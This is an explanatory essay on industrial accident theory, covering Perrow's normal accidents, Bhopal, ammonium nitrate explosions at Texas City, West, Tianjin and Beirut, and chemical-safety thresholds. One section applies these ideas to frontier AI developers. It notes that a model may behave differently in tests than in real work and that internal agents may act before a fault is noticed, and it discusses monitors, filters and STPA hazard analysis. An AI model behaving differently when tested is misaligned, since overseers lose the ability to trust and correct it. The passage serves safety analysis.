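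A company defending a hazardous technology will naturally point to its best plant. That plant shows what careful operators can achieve and roughly what it costs, but it is a poor guide to the total risk. Imagine ten plants, nine with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year and one with a one-in-20 chance. The bad plant accounts for about 85% of the expected disasters, so an inspector who toured only the other nine would miss most of the risk. The best plant also may not stay the best. Institute had four owners in 25 years, and the explosion that came closest to its MIC happened under the fourth.

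A reasonable test of a technology is how much damage its worst likely operator could do, and whether the design could reduce it. Banning every technology that a bad operator could misuse would be unfair, since it would leave hardly any. To stay safe, Institute's tanks needed cold MIC, trained staff and accurate instruments every day for decades. DuPont's process in Texas had only a few pounds of MIC in the pipes, so it could not have released a cloud like Bhopal's however badly its operators behaved.

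## Are accidents inevitable in complex chemical plants?

The comparison with Institute suggests that careful operators can prevent many accidents. But Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that in some industries even the most careful operators cannot prevent all of them. His book *Normal Accidents* came out in early 1984, months before the Bhopal disaster. It grew out of a paper on Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of a reactor core melted in 1979.

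Perrow called an accident "normal" because it follows from the design of a system, not because it happens often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in the second edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999).

### Complexity and coupling

A normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, needs two conditions. One is interactive complexity, where failures in different parts of a system can combine in ways its designers did not expect and its operators cannot work out in time. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started but pushed water against valves left closed after maintenance. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but its indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. According to *Book Review*, a guide to Perrow's book for an Ohio University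 course, these failures combined within 13 seconds. Perrow thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

Such combinations are more likely where unrelated equipment stands close together, where one component serves two purposes, or where instruments measure things only indirectly. A chemical plant often saves fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. If the heat exchanger between them fails, both stages go wrong at once and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle just stops the stations after it. Perrow calls this kind of interaction linear. Perhaps 90% of the interactions in a complex system are linear, compared with 99% in a simpler one, so 100 out of every 1,000 interactions could surprise the operators instead of 10.

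The other condition is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part quickly affects the rest, with little slack to absorb it. A chemical reaction continues while the staff decide what to do, and a spare pump or tank can help only if someone installed it beforehand. A university is loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class or the students can come back next week.

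Perrow put the two conditions on the axes of a chart. These are some of his examples:

| | Mostly linear | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tightly coupled | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools | Universities, mines, research and development firms |

When a dam fails, nobody can stop the water, but everyone understands what is happening. A university has many surprises but has time to deal with them. Perrow expected normal accidents in the top right-hand cell, where operators don't understand what is happening and have no time to work it out.

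He put chemical plants there because they transform materials instead of assembling them. A worker can see that a car has no door, but nobody can see a reaction inside a steel vessel, and engineers sometimes know that a process works without knowing why. The industry was also a good test of the theory because bad management was unlikely to explain all of its accidents. It was large, mature and mostly well run, and it had strong financial reasons to avoid accidents.

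### An accident in a reformer

Perrow illustrates the problem with a conference paper by an engineer whose plant had suffered a serious failure. The plant had a reformer, a furnace that burns fuel gas to heat a chemical process. The exhaust flows through a convection section, where pipes recover some of its heat.

During start-up, the operators had to reduce the fuel pressure. Their procedure assumed that this would lower the process temperature at the reformer outlet, so they could use that temperature to judge whether they had reduced the fuel enough. But when there was too much fuel for the air supply, the surplus passed unburned into the convection section and had no effect on the outlet temperature.

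Suppose a furnace has enough air to burn 100 units of fuel. If the operators cut the fuel from 120 units to 105, the furnace still burns 100 and the temperature stays the same. The operators cannot tell from the temperature gauge that the surplus has fallen from 20 units to 5, or that those 5 units are still going into the convection section, where they may burn later.

Other problems made the heat harder to control. An auxiliary boiler had an unexpected effect, the zinc oxide used to remove sulphur added heat, the fan speed was a design problem, and some louvers (slats that control the flow of air) had stuck. Engineers added instruments when they rebuilt the unit, though Perrow thought there was little they could reasonably do about the louvers.

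Perrow seems right that this was more than a careless operator's mistake, since the procedure was based on a misunderstanding of how the furnace behaved. The case is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. Once the engineer understood the problem, he could set a simple limit of 900 °F (about 480 °C), and he thought this knowledge would have prevented the failure. He also worried that staff would leave and the lesson would be forgotten, and said that a plant that needs "superhuman operators" should be changed. Someone at the conference who ran older plants was gloomier, saying, "I don't think anybody is sophisticated enough to operate the plant safely."

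Each repair of this kind removes one unexpected interaction. Whether accidents are inevitable depends on how many remain, and on whether engineers add new ones faster than they learn from experience to remove the old ones.

### How safeguards can cause accidents

Safeguards are one source of new interactions. Engineers may put a check valve between two tanks so that liquid can flow from the first to the second but not back. The first tank is normally at higher pressure, so the valve may stand open for years. When the pressure reverses, dirt, rust or a weak spring may keep the valve from closing. Staff who rely on the valve may also have watched the pressures less closely than they would have without it.

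A safeguard is also one more part that can fail, and its failure can do damage even when nothing else is wrong. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. One tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, his term for failures that follow one another in a way designers could have anticipated.

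Extra alarms can cause more needless shutdowns, even when they work independently. Suppose a plant shuts down whenever any one of three sensors detects danger, and each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month. The chance of a needless shutdown is about 3% a month, compared with 1% for a single sensor. These shutdowns add risk because restarting is one of the most dangerous operations in a chemical plant. Engineers can require two sensors to agree, which greatly reduces false alarms, but the device that compares their readings can fail too.

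James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, argued that layers of automatic protection can leave operators unable to understand what their plant is doing. They spend most of their time watching it run normally, and then have to diagnose the rare faults that the automatic systems could not handle.

Safeguards are still useful on balance, since even a check valve that fails one time in 20 works the other 19. But the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety, and an engineer who adds one should ask how it affects the rest of the plant and what people will stop doing because it is there.

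### Was Bhopal a normal accident?

Perrow disagreed with the many people who thought Bhopal had proved him right. One of them, a reviewer in MIT Technology Review (2000), wrote that the disaster was one of several that bore out his warnings "perfectly".

Parts of the accident do fit the theory. Before Bhopal, according to Ayres and Rohatgi, there was no known case of commercial-grade MIC starting to react with itself without an added catalyst. Chemists generally thought that traces of phosgene kept it stable, but did not know how. The temperature gauge stopped at 25 °C, so the operators could not see how hot the tank had become. Gupta (2004), in *Bhopal and the Global Movement on Process Safety*, points out that the line connecting the two vent pipes was a modification to the design. Ayres and Rohatgi doubted that anyone could know enough about such a process to design a totally safe plant.

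*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Bhopal does not fit this definition, because not everyone there tried that hard. Perrow blamed management failures and wrote that the accident was "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it". His earlier encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, called it clearly avoidable and blamed large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. The evidence supports him, since Union Carbide's own auditors had found many of the faults two years before the accident.

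Whether the Bhopal accident was inevitable depends a little on how water got into the tank. If it got in because nobody had inserted a slip blind, this was a known fault with a known remedy. The clogged valve in Bloch's account is much closer to the hidden interactions Perrow described, although that account also starts with rusty pipes.

Bhopal still changed Perrow's thinking. Gupta quotes him as calling it "the most theoretically significant catastrophe", because he had to explain why there had been only one such disaster. Hundreds of plants had held enough dangerous material for a similar one, some of them for decades. Perrow concluded that catastrophes are "hard to arrange". They require a large release of gas, wind blowing towards a crowded area, houses that let the gas in, and residents with no warning and little help from the plant. He called this combination the "Union Carbide factor".

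Without that combination, a serious accident may kill few people or none. The explosion at Flixborough happened on a Saturday, when few workers were at the plant and many townspeople were out shopping. A cloud of flammable vapour once spread through a Florida suburb at night, when there was no traffic to ignite it. According to Perrow, the US government counted 17 releases over 20 years that had the potential of Bhopal but not the other conditions. (Gupta gives the period as 25 years.)

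Those 17 releases that avoided catastrophe are limited evidence that the risk is low. If each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of them did. But luck doesn't explain every escape, because companies and governments can keep homes away from plants and teach residents what to do.

### Can good organisations avoid the problem?

High-reliability theory is based on studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied examples such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the low accident rates to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level.

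They also had a possible answer to a problem that Perrow thought insoluble. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because local staff have no time to debate what to do, but complex systems need local control, because the people closest to a fault are most likely to understand it. Aircraft carriers combine the two to some extent. They have a strict chain of command, but junior sailors can stop a landing if they see danger. Perrow himself found chemical plant operators who overrode the automatic system and shut down sections by hand. He admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to say how serious the conflict was there.

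The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate, because competing interests within organisations made training ineffective and prevented people from learning from mistakes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also thought the theory's conclusions had limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason for caution is that air traffic control became safer partly through redesign, with separation rules and narrow routes that gave controllers more room for error, so good organisation alone may not explain its record.

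The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the risk of a disaster at one plant is much smaller than the risk across an industry. Imagine 500 plants, each so well run that its chance of a disaster is only one in 10,000 a year. A single plant has about a 0.4% chance of a disaster in 40 years, and its managers could reasonably call it safe. Across all 500 plants, though, there would be a disaster every 20 years on average. High-reliability methods could make that interval much longer, but some risk would remain.

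### Hopkins's objections

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, made a more basic criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its terms are badly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects.

Perrow's own estimates support the objection that the theory covers few accidents. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Perrow estimated that about 10% of these were accidents, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1% of the reports.

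Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. Perrow did not count the complex interactions in each industry before placing it on his chart. He put chemical plants in the dangerous corner, where both are high, yet later in the book said that they were "not extremely high on complexity and coupling". Without a measurement, people may call a system complex because it has had a baffling accident, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

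Hopkins's work on other disasters gives more weight to warnings that organisations had ignored or lost. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The company's experts knew about the hazard, but the plant's operating procedures did not cover it, and this helped cause the explosion. The accident also partly fits Perrow's theory, because tight coupling made the fire harder to put out. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), which discusses Hopkins's study, describes how fuel from two neighbouring plants kept feeding the fire through connections that staff poorly understood.

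Perrow had answers to most of these points. He had always said that system accidents were rare, but thought they still mattered if they could kill hundreds of people. He also thought that warnings look clearer after an accident. Investigators blame the faults they find at a plant that exploded, but nobody checks how many plants have the same faults and never explode. According to Perrow, federal inspectors declared the Institute plant very safe shortly before the leak of August 1985, then returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. His point about hindsight is a good reply where the warnings were vague, but it is much less convincing for Bhopal, where the auditors had listed specific faults in writing.

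Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker found a way to rate complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and Perrow said their results supported his theory. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), a later paper by Wolf, notes how few such tests there had been since 1984. Even a strong link between complexity and accidents would show only that complexity raises the risk, not that accidents are inevitable when operators are careful.

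Sagan added group interests and power to Perrow's theory, and Perrow welcomed this version. Hopkins replied that such additions replace the original theory instead of expanding it, which may be his best point. His objection seems fair for Bhopal, where one hardly needs complexity to explain why a loss-making plant had a disconnected flare.

### Smaller concentrations, whatever the cause

Perrow's later work relied less on the distinction between normal and preventable accidents. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which covers natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorism, he argued that society should reduce the damage any failure could do. According to American Scientist's review, this included reducing concentrations of explosive, toxic or flammable material, and of people living near it. Perrow also wanted to break up concentrations of corporate and political power, partly because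 powerful companies could resist attempts to deal with the other two.

At Bhopal, a tank that held one tonne of methyl isocyanate instead of 42 would have limited the release however the water got in. A slip blind would have helped only if the water came from pipe washing, and a better lock only if the cause was sabotage.

Perrow also had little faith that regulators would keep large hazards under control. *Thinking about disaster* (2011) quotes his view that people inside and outside organisations use them for purposes that "have little to do with their announced goals". If he is right, storing less of a dangerous chemical is more dependable than relying on a promise to inspect a large tank of it.

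Splitting a chemical stock among several sites makes the worst single accident smaller but does not by itself reduce the average loss. Suppose one site holds 100 tonnes and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing it all, an average loss of 0.1 tonnes a year. If ten sites each hold 10 tonnes and have the same chance of losing it all, the average loss is still 0.1 tonnes a year, but the worst single accident is a tenth as large. If each smaller site is twice as likely to have an accident, the average loss doubles. Using less of the chemical, as in inherently safer design, can reduce both the average loss and the worst case.

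This proposal also conflicts somewhat with Perrow's earlier advice to loosen coupling. A stock of MIC is the kind of slack he recommended, and DuPont's process, which kept almost none, was more tightly coupled. But a breakdown there would mostly have disrupted the company's production, while the slack at Bhopal was a tank of poison beside a shantytown. Where the two remedies conflict, a smaller stock is usually better for the people living nearby.

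### What can an AI developer pause?

Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and a frontier AI developer is partly such a firm. Training a model resembles the chemical processes he described in that developers know it works but often cannot explain why the model gives a particular answer. Unlike a runaway reaction, training stops when someone stops the computers, but other parts of the business are harder to interrupt.

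| Activity | Source of complexity | Can the developer pause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | Nobody fully understands what it has learned | Yes, and resume from a saved copy, though idle chips are expensive |
| Testing it | It may behave differently in tests and in real work | Yes, though a planned release creates pressure to finish |
| Using agents internally | Models, software tools and monitoring systems affect each other | Yes, but an agent may do a lot before anyone notices a fault |
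| Selling access | Customers connect the model to systems the developer cannot see | Yes, but customers' own services may stop working |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can change the model and run it | Only before publication |

A developer that can pause may still choose not to. Bayer restarted its methomyl unit in August 2008 before the equipment was ready, though nothing in the chemistry forced it to. Managers can turn a loosely coupled process into a tightly coupled one by promising a product too soon or by cutting the spare staff and equipment that would allow a delay.

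A useful measure of coupling compares the time people have to stop a fault with the time they need. By the time the pressure gauge at Bhopal showed any sign of trouble, it was probably too late to shut off the water safely. An AI developer could measure the time needed by planting a harmless fault in an internal agent's work and timing how long staff took to notice it and stop the agent. If the agent could do irreversible damage in less time than that, the developer should count the work as tightly coupled, even if there is an off switch.

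In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) points out that developers surround a model with input filters, output monitors, identity checks and emergency procedures. Testing each one separately could miss a problem that appears only when they work together. Perrow's diagnosis is similar, but Mylius is more hopeful about finding such problems in advance.

Mylius recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask what would happen if someone left it out, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time or kept it up for the wrong length of time. At Bhopal, for example, they would have had to ask what would happen if nobody inserted a slip blind before washing the pipes, or if the refrigeration stayed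 off for months.

Some evidence suggests that the method works on software. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Fixing those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that engineers can find some dangerous interactions before they cause an accident, but not that they can find them all. When Mylius wrote in September 2025, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method of this kind.

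## Why do ammonium nitrate stores keep exploding?

Perrow's theory does little to explain ammonium nitrate explosions, because a heap of fertiliser in a shed has no reactor, pumps or control room. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate to supply nitrogen, usually as small hard pellets called prills. Mixed with fuel oil, it is also a common explosive in mining. Sparks, friction and ordinary knocks don't usually set off the pure fertiliser, and some stores have burned to the ground without exploding, but others have exploded and killed hundreds of people.

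### How a fire becomes a detonation

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) describes what happens when ammonium nitrate gets hot. It melts at between 155 and 169 °C. Up to about 250 °C it breaks down mainly into nitrous oxide and steam:

NH₄NO₃ → N₂O + 2 H₂O

Manufacturers use this reaction, under careful control, to make nitrous oxide for hospitals. A detonation is much more violent. It passes through the material faster than sound, sends out a shock wave, and turns the ammonium nitrate into nitrogen, oxygen and steam:

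2 NH₄NO₃ → 2 N₂ + O₂ + 4 H₂O

Contamination is dangerous because ammonium nitrate releases spare oxygen when it breaks down. A tonne can release 200 kg, a fifth of its weight, which can burn any fuel mixed into it. Using up all that oxygen would take about 58 kg of fuel oil, close to the 6% or so used in the mining explosive. Soot, sawdust or melted roofing can also act as fuel, though they mix in less evenly.

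Heat makes the fertiliser more sensitive to shock. At about 260 °C, the molten fertiliser fills with small gas bubbles. A shock heats these bubbles intensely, so the foam detonates much more easily than solid pellets do.

Confinement traps the gases from burning ammonium nitrate. After two ships blew up at Texas City in 1947, Macy, Dudderar and colleagues (1947) studied ammonium nitrate fires at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons laboratory. They found that when ammonium nitrate burns with paper or wood, the gases given off can explode and set off the unburned fertiliser. A ship's hold can trap these gases, and perhaps a wooden bin can too.

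The size of the heap matters because a detonation loses energy at the edges of the material and dies out if the material is too narrow. A heap of loose prills has to be about a metre across to sustain one. In the 1960s the US Bureau of Mines burned ammonium nitrate in many experiments without a detonation. But in cardboard tubes a metre wide, mining explosive could set off plain ammonium nitrate up to 19 feet (about 6 metres) away. Narrower tubes of ammonium nitrate did not detonate. The Bureau concluded that a small sample's failure to explode is little evidence of how a large heap will behave.

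Even large heaps of ammonium nitrate are unpredictable in a fire. A 1973 fire at an Oklahoma plant detonated only a few of the 14,000 tons in storage. Texas fertiliser stores at Bryan in 2009 and Athens in 2014 burned down without exploding.

### Texas City and West

At about 8 a.m. on 16 April 1947, dockers at Texas City, a port of about 20,000 people, opened a hold of the French-owned ship Grandcamp and smelled smoke. The ship had loaded 2,300 tons of ammonium nitrate in paper bags. According to *Texas City, Texas, Disaster* (1947), by the Fire Prevention and Engineering Bureau of Texas and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire may have started with a cigarette or smouldered overnight. The dockers tried two containers of water and a fire extinguisher, then called for a hose, but someone ordered them not to use it because water would damage the cargo. The crew may have tried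 to smother the fire with steam, but steam works poorly on a cargo that supplies its own oxygen.

The fire department got the call at about 8:30, and the ship exploded at 9:12, killing all 26 firemen on the dock. Flying glass injured children in schools more than a mile away, and inspectors later declared 539 buildings unsafe to live or work in. *Explosions of Ammonium Nitrate Fertilizer on Board the S.S. Grandcamp* (Kintz, Jones and Carpenter, 1948) reports 468 dead, 100 missing and 3,000 injured as of that June.

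The bags were labelled as fertiliser and ammonium nitrate, with their weight and percentage of nitrogen, but carried no warning. They had probably come from an Army ordnance plant. The War Department's safety manual classed ammonium nitrate as an explosive when it was stored near other explosives, while the Department of Agriculture did not consider it explosive in paper bags unless explosives were stored with it. About 75,000 tons had passed through the port in the previous six months, so the dockers had good reason to think it was ordinary cargo.

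A second ship, the High Flyer, was carrying 961 tons of ammonium nitrate and 2,000 tons of sulphur. It caught fire after the first explosion and blew up 16 hours later, as tugs were trying to tow it away. But ammonium nitrate in one of the warehouses survived both blasts and the fires. Some bags in another warehouse caught fire six days later and burned away in about an hour without exploding.

The West Fertilizer Company was a farm supply shop in West, a Texas town of 2,800 people. It kept between 40 and 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in a wooden building, and a railcar outside held another 100 tons. On 17 April 2013 someone reported a fire there at 7:29 p.m., and about 30 tons exploded 22 minutes later. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The railcar toppled over, but its load did not detonate. In January 2016 investigators were still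 considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson as possible causes of the fire.

The firefighters knew the building held ammonium nitrate because the company had told their department how much it kept and where. But their drills at the site had covered only the tanks of ammonia, a toxic gas, which worried them more. The chief and his assistant were considering a full evacuation, though neither expected the fertiliser to explode. The state's 349-page manual on hazardous materials mentioned ammonium nitrate twice but didn't cover its explosion hazard.

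The U.S. Chemical Safety Board offers three possible explanations for the detonation. In the most detailed, a fire short of air coated the heap of ammonium nitrate in soot while plastic and asphalt dripped onto it from above. The fire then burned through to fresh air and grew much hotter. For five or six minutes it heated the blackened surface, which turned to foam, and an explosion in the gas above set off the foam and then the heap. This explanation fits photographs in which the smoke changes from dark to lighter. It also fits the fire at Bryan, which had plenty of air, gave off light smoke and caused no explosion. But nobody has tested the full sequence on a large heap, and the Board says the exact cause may never be known.

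An apartment block stood 450 feet (137 metres) from the explosion, and two residents died there. A school was 100 feet further away, but it was empty because the fire started in the evening. The company had been there since the early 1960s, before the town built that school in about 1985 and a high school nearby in 2000. The town apparently didn't see the fertiliser as a reason to build elsewhere.

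### Tianjin and Beirut

On 12 August 2015, a fire started in nitrocellulose at a warehouse run by a company called Ruihai in Tianjin, a port city in northern China. Nitrocellulose is a flammable ingredient of lacquers that has to stay damp to be safe. According to Swiss Re's *Analysis of Tianjin Port Explosion*, which summarises the official investigation, damaged packaging let the nitrocellulose dry out and it caught fire by itself. The flames reached 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which caused most of the damage. The investigators found that the warehouse should not have kept so many hazardous chemicals together.

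The Tianjin explosions killed 165 people and left eight missing. Scientific American's *Firm in China Chemical Blast Skirted Safety Rules* reports that 99 of the dead were firefighters and 11 were police officers. An investigator told state television that the firefighters had not known what they were dealing with, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Chinese Investigators Blame Illegal Chemicals for Tianjin Port Explosion*. Shock waves damaged nearby apartment buildings, and several thousand people moved into schools, according to DW's *Chinese military teams search for clues to blast* (2015).

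Some officials could have known more about the warehouse than the firefighters did. Environmental inspectors had described it in 2014 as a store for dangerous and toxic chemicals. Philstar's *China probe says stored chemical caused Tianjin blasts* (2016) reports that the warehouse had no licence and held the ammonium nitrate illegally, and that 25 officials faced prosecution on suspicion of offences including bribery.

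In Beirut, many officials knew about the ammonium nitrate for years. The Herald reports that the ship Rhosus was supposedly taking 2,750 tons of it from Georgia to Mozambique when the ship stopped in Beirut in 2013. The cargo ended up in a port warehouse and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon*, stayed there in unsafe conditions for nearly six years. On 4 August 2020 a fire broke out in the warehouse, which also held fireworks, and the ammonium nitrate exploded.

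Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) calls the Beirut port blast one of the largest non-nuclear explosions in history and says it damaged more than half the city. The blast killed 218 people, injured about 7,000 and displaced more than 300,000, according to TRT World's *Top Lebanese officials implicated in Beirut blast, UN probe recommended* (2021). Aya Majzoub, a Human Rights Watch researcher, said that every official named in the report had known of the danger and had a duty to act. Better labels might have saved lives at Texas City, but officials in Beirut had already received repeated warnings.

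### How far does a blast reach?

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure therefore grows only with the cube root of the energy:

R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ / E₁)^(1/3)

Eight times the energy doubles the distance, and 1,000 times the energy makes it ten times as great.

Engineers usually state an explosion's energy as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Consultants to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that about 11.3 tonnes of TNT (12.5 US tons) best matched the damage at West. For Beirut, *Shock Wave in the Beirut Explosion* (Czarnecki, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2025) lists published figures from about 200 to 1,120 tonnes. One group timed the shock wave in social media videos, and its best estimate was 500 tonnes. *Explosion analysis from images*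 (2020) cites two other best estimates, of about 640 and 650 tonnes.

On the 500-tonne estimate, the Beirut explosion released about 44 times as much energy as the one in West. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so each level of pressure reached about 3.5 times as far in Beirut.

| Place in West | Distance from the explosion | Distance for the same pressure in Beirut |
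| --- | --- | --- |
| Apartment block, destroyed | 137 m | About 480 m |
| Intermediate school, later demolished | 168 m | About 590 m |
| High school, later demolished | 385 m | About 1,360 m |
| Middle school, badly damaged but repairable | 610 m | About 2,150 m |

The factor would be 2.6 with the lowest estimate for Beirut and 4.6 with the highest, instead of 3.5. Time scales like distance, so the high pressure also lasted about 3.5 times as long in Beirut. A longer push can bring down a wall that survives a short one, so the table probably understates the damage at those distances. Comparing ammonium nitrate with TNT also adds some error. *Beirut explosion* (2020) reports that the blast researcher Dewey found the explosion produced less pressure at close range than TNT of the same energy, and slightly more further away. Both explosions involved ammonium nitrate, so some of this error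 may cancel out.

The Beirut explosion exposed about 12 times as much area to a given pressure as the one at West, and it killed about 15 times as many people. The two ratios are close partly by chance, because most of the dead at West were responders right beside the fire, while the Beirut explosion hit a capital city.

The estimates also suggest that much of the Beirut cargo did not contribute to the blast. At West, each ton that detonated released about as much energy as 0.42 tons of TNT. At that rate, 2,750 tons would have equaled about 1,150 tons of TNT, roughly twice the best estimates for Beirut. Some of the ammonium nitrate may have burned or scattered without detonating, or may no longer have been in the warehouse by 2020.

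### A hazard that travels with the product

Unlike MIC, ammonium nitrate is sold to customers, and it can still explode when the farmer buys it. The shop in West also stocked Sevin, the carbaryl insecticide, but only the ammonium nitrate became a danger to the whole town while in the shop, because it was stored in a large heap in a wooden bin and the building caught fire.

Most of the danger from ammonium nitrate is at the many sites that store it, whereas a regulator who wants to prevent a release of MIC can start with the few factories that make or use it. Only two companies made the fertiliser grade in the United States at the time of the West investigation, and inspecting them would have done nothing about the wooden bins that held it at West. In October 2015, Texas alone had 40 sites storing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of it. Of these, 33 were within a quarter of a mile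 of a home, and 19 were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

The dangerous sites also change, since a dock may hold thousands of tons of ammonium nitrate one week and none the next. A country can have a disaster without making the chemical or even ordering it. The cargo that exploded in Beirut was bound for Mozambique. The ammonium nitrate on the Grandcamp was also only passing through the port at Texas City, although the explosion wrecked a large chemical plant nearby.

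Anyone with enough storage space can create a site capable of a catastrophe, but it takes far more ammonium nitrate than a few sacks in a barn. The disasters at Texas City and Beirut, which killed hundreds of people, each involved more than 2,000 tons. The hazard is therefore not diffuse in the way that household wiring is.

Storing ammonium nitrate in smaller heaps limits the worst explosion, but the danger zone shrinks less than the heap does. If a company splits one heap equally among eight towns, an explosion in any of them reaches half as far and covers a quarter of the area. Together, the eight danger zones cover twice as much ground as the original one. More people may then live near a heap, though far fewer can die in one explosion. Moving a single heap away from homes avoids this trade-off, as long as the town does not later grow towards it.

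### Why does it keep happening?

Ammonium nitrate usually does not explode, so experience with it can be misleading. Workers at Oppau in Germany had used explosives many times to break up hardened fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate, but in 1921 doing so detonated a 4,500-ton heap and killed at least 450 people. The dockers at Texas City and the firefighters at West had similar reasons for confidence. Someone who has seen ten loads arrive safely, or even one burn without exploding, has learned very little about the rare fire that ends in a detonation.

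Responsibility also passes from one organisation to the next. The manufacturer chooses the label, the port chooses the warehouse, and the fire brigade may not learn what is inside until it is burning. After the Texas City explosion in 1947, the Fire Prevention and Engineering Bureau and the National Board of Fire Underwriters recommended that ports tell the fire chief about every ship carrying hazardous cargo. They also recommended keeping ammonium nitrate in fire-resistant buildings with sprinklers, with a clear space between it and other materials. Later stores still lacked these precautions. Sixty-six years after Texas City, the store at West was a wooden building without sprinklers, and its firefighters had no plan for an ammonium nitrate fire. In Beirut, the ammonium nitrate shared a warehouse with fireworks.

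Unwanted cargo is particularly hard to deal with. A shop expects to sell its fertiliser, so its heap shrinks during the growing season, and the owner loses money if the stock burns. Nobody was waiting to sell the cargo that exploded in Beirut, and officials could avoid the expense and effort of moving it by leaving it where it was. The owner of an illegal store like the one in Tianjin risks prosecution by telling the fire brigade what it holds.

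Rules often leave gaps between these organisations. AIHA's *CSB* (2016), from an American association of workplace health specialists, reports that fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate fell under a "patchwork" of US standards and that neither the EPA nor OSHA covered it adequately. Thresholds can also exempt small sites. In 2015 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes, barred combustible materials in new ammonium nitrate stores and required alarms and fire suppression in existing stores built of them. But its codes have legal force only where a government adopts them, and only nine of the 40 Texas sites were in places with a fire code.

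The criminal case in Lebanon has moved slowly since the explosion. In September 2026 the justice minister said that Judge Tarek Bitar had finished investigating and sent the file to prosecutors, according to Naharnet's *Nassar says port blast indictment expected in October* (2026). The minister expected prosecutors to finish their review by about the end of October. On 30 November Naharnet's *Abboud stresses port blast indictment before year's end* (2026) reported that the head of the Higher Judicial Council was now promising an indictment before the end of the year. More than six years after the explosion, nobody had been punished. A trial could establish who received each warning and who had the authority to move the cargo, which would be more useful to other ports than a better estimate of the size of the blast.

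## Can small firms cause disasters that regulators overlook?

Governments usually use lists to decide which chemical sites to regulate. These lists deliberately leave out most small operators, but they also omit some dangerous chemicals by mistake. In the United States, two lists determine which sites must run a full safety programme for dangerous chemicals. Neither included ammonium nitrate fertiliser, so a shop in West, Texas, that stored it was not required to run a programme for the chemical that destroyed the shop.

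### Lists and thresholds

In the United States, OSHA's process safety standard lists 131 distinct toxic or reactive chemicals, each with a threshold quantity, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). The standard also covers makers of explosives, and processes with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas in one place. Companies above a threshold must carry out a 14-part programme that includes analysing what could go wrong. The EPA's accident prevention rules have a separate list of toxic and flammable chemicals, and require companies to work out how far a worst-case release could travel.

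The European Union's Seveso Directive sets two quantity thresholds for most substances it covers. A site above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. A site above the upper threshold must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

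These are some of the thresholds in the three laws, in tonnes:

| Substance | OSHA | EPA | Seveso, lower tier | Seveso, upper tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIC | 0.11 | 4.5 | None (sites go straight to the upper tier) | 0.15 |
| Chlorine | 0.68 | 1.1 | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50 | 200 |
| Ammonium nitrate, ordinary fertiliser grade | Not listed | Not listed | 1,250 | 5,000 |

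Europe does list the fertiliser, but the stock at West would have been far below even the lower tier.

Suppose two American companies use the same flammable solvent, one with 9,900 pounds in its process and the other with 10,100. The second has 2% more, and by the cube-root rule for explosions, its blast would reach about 0.7% further. Yet only the second company has to carry out the 14-part programme. The first still has a general duty to protect its workers from recognised hazards, but for unlisted reactive chemicals, OSHA has tended to enforce that duty only after an accident.

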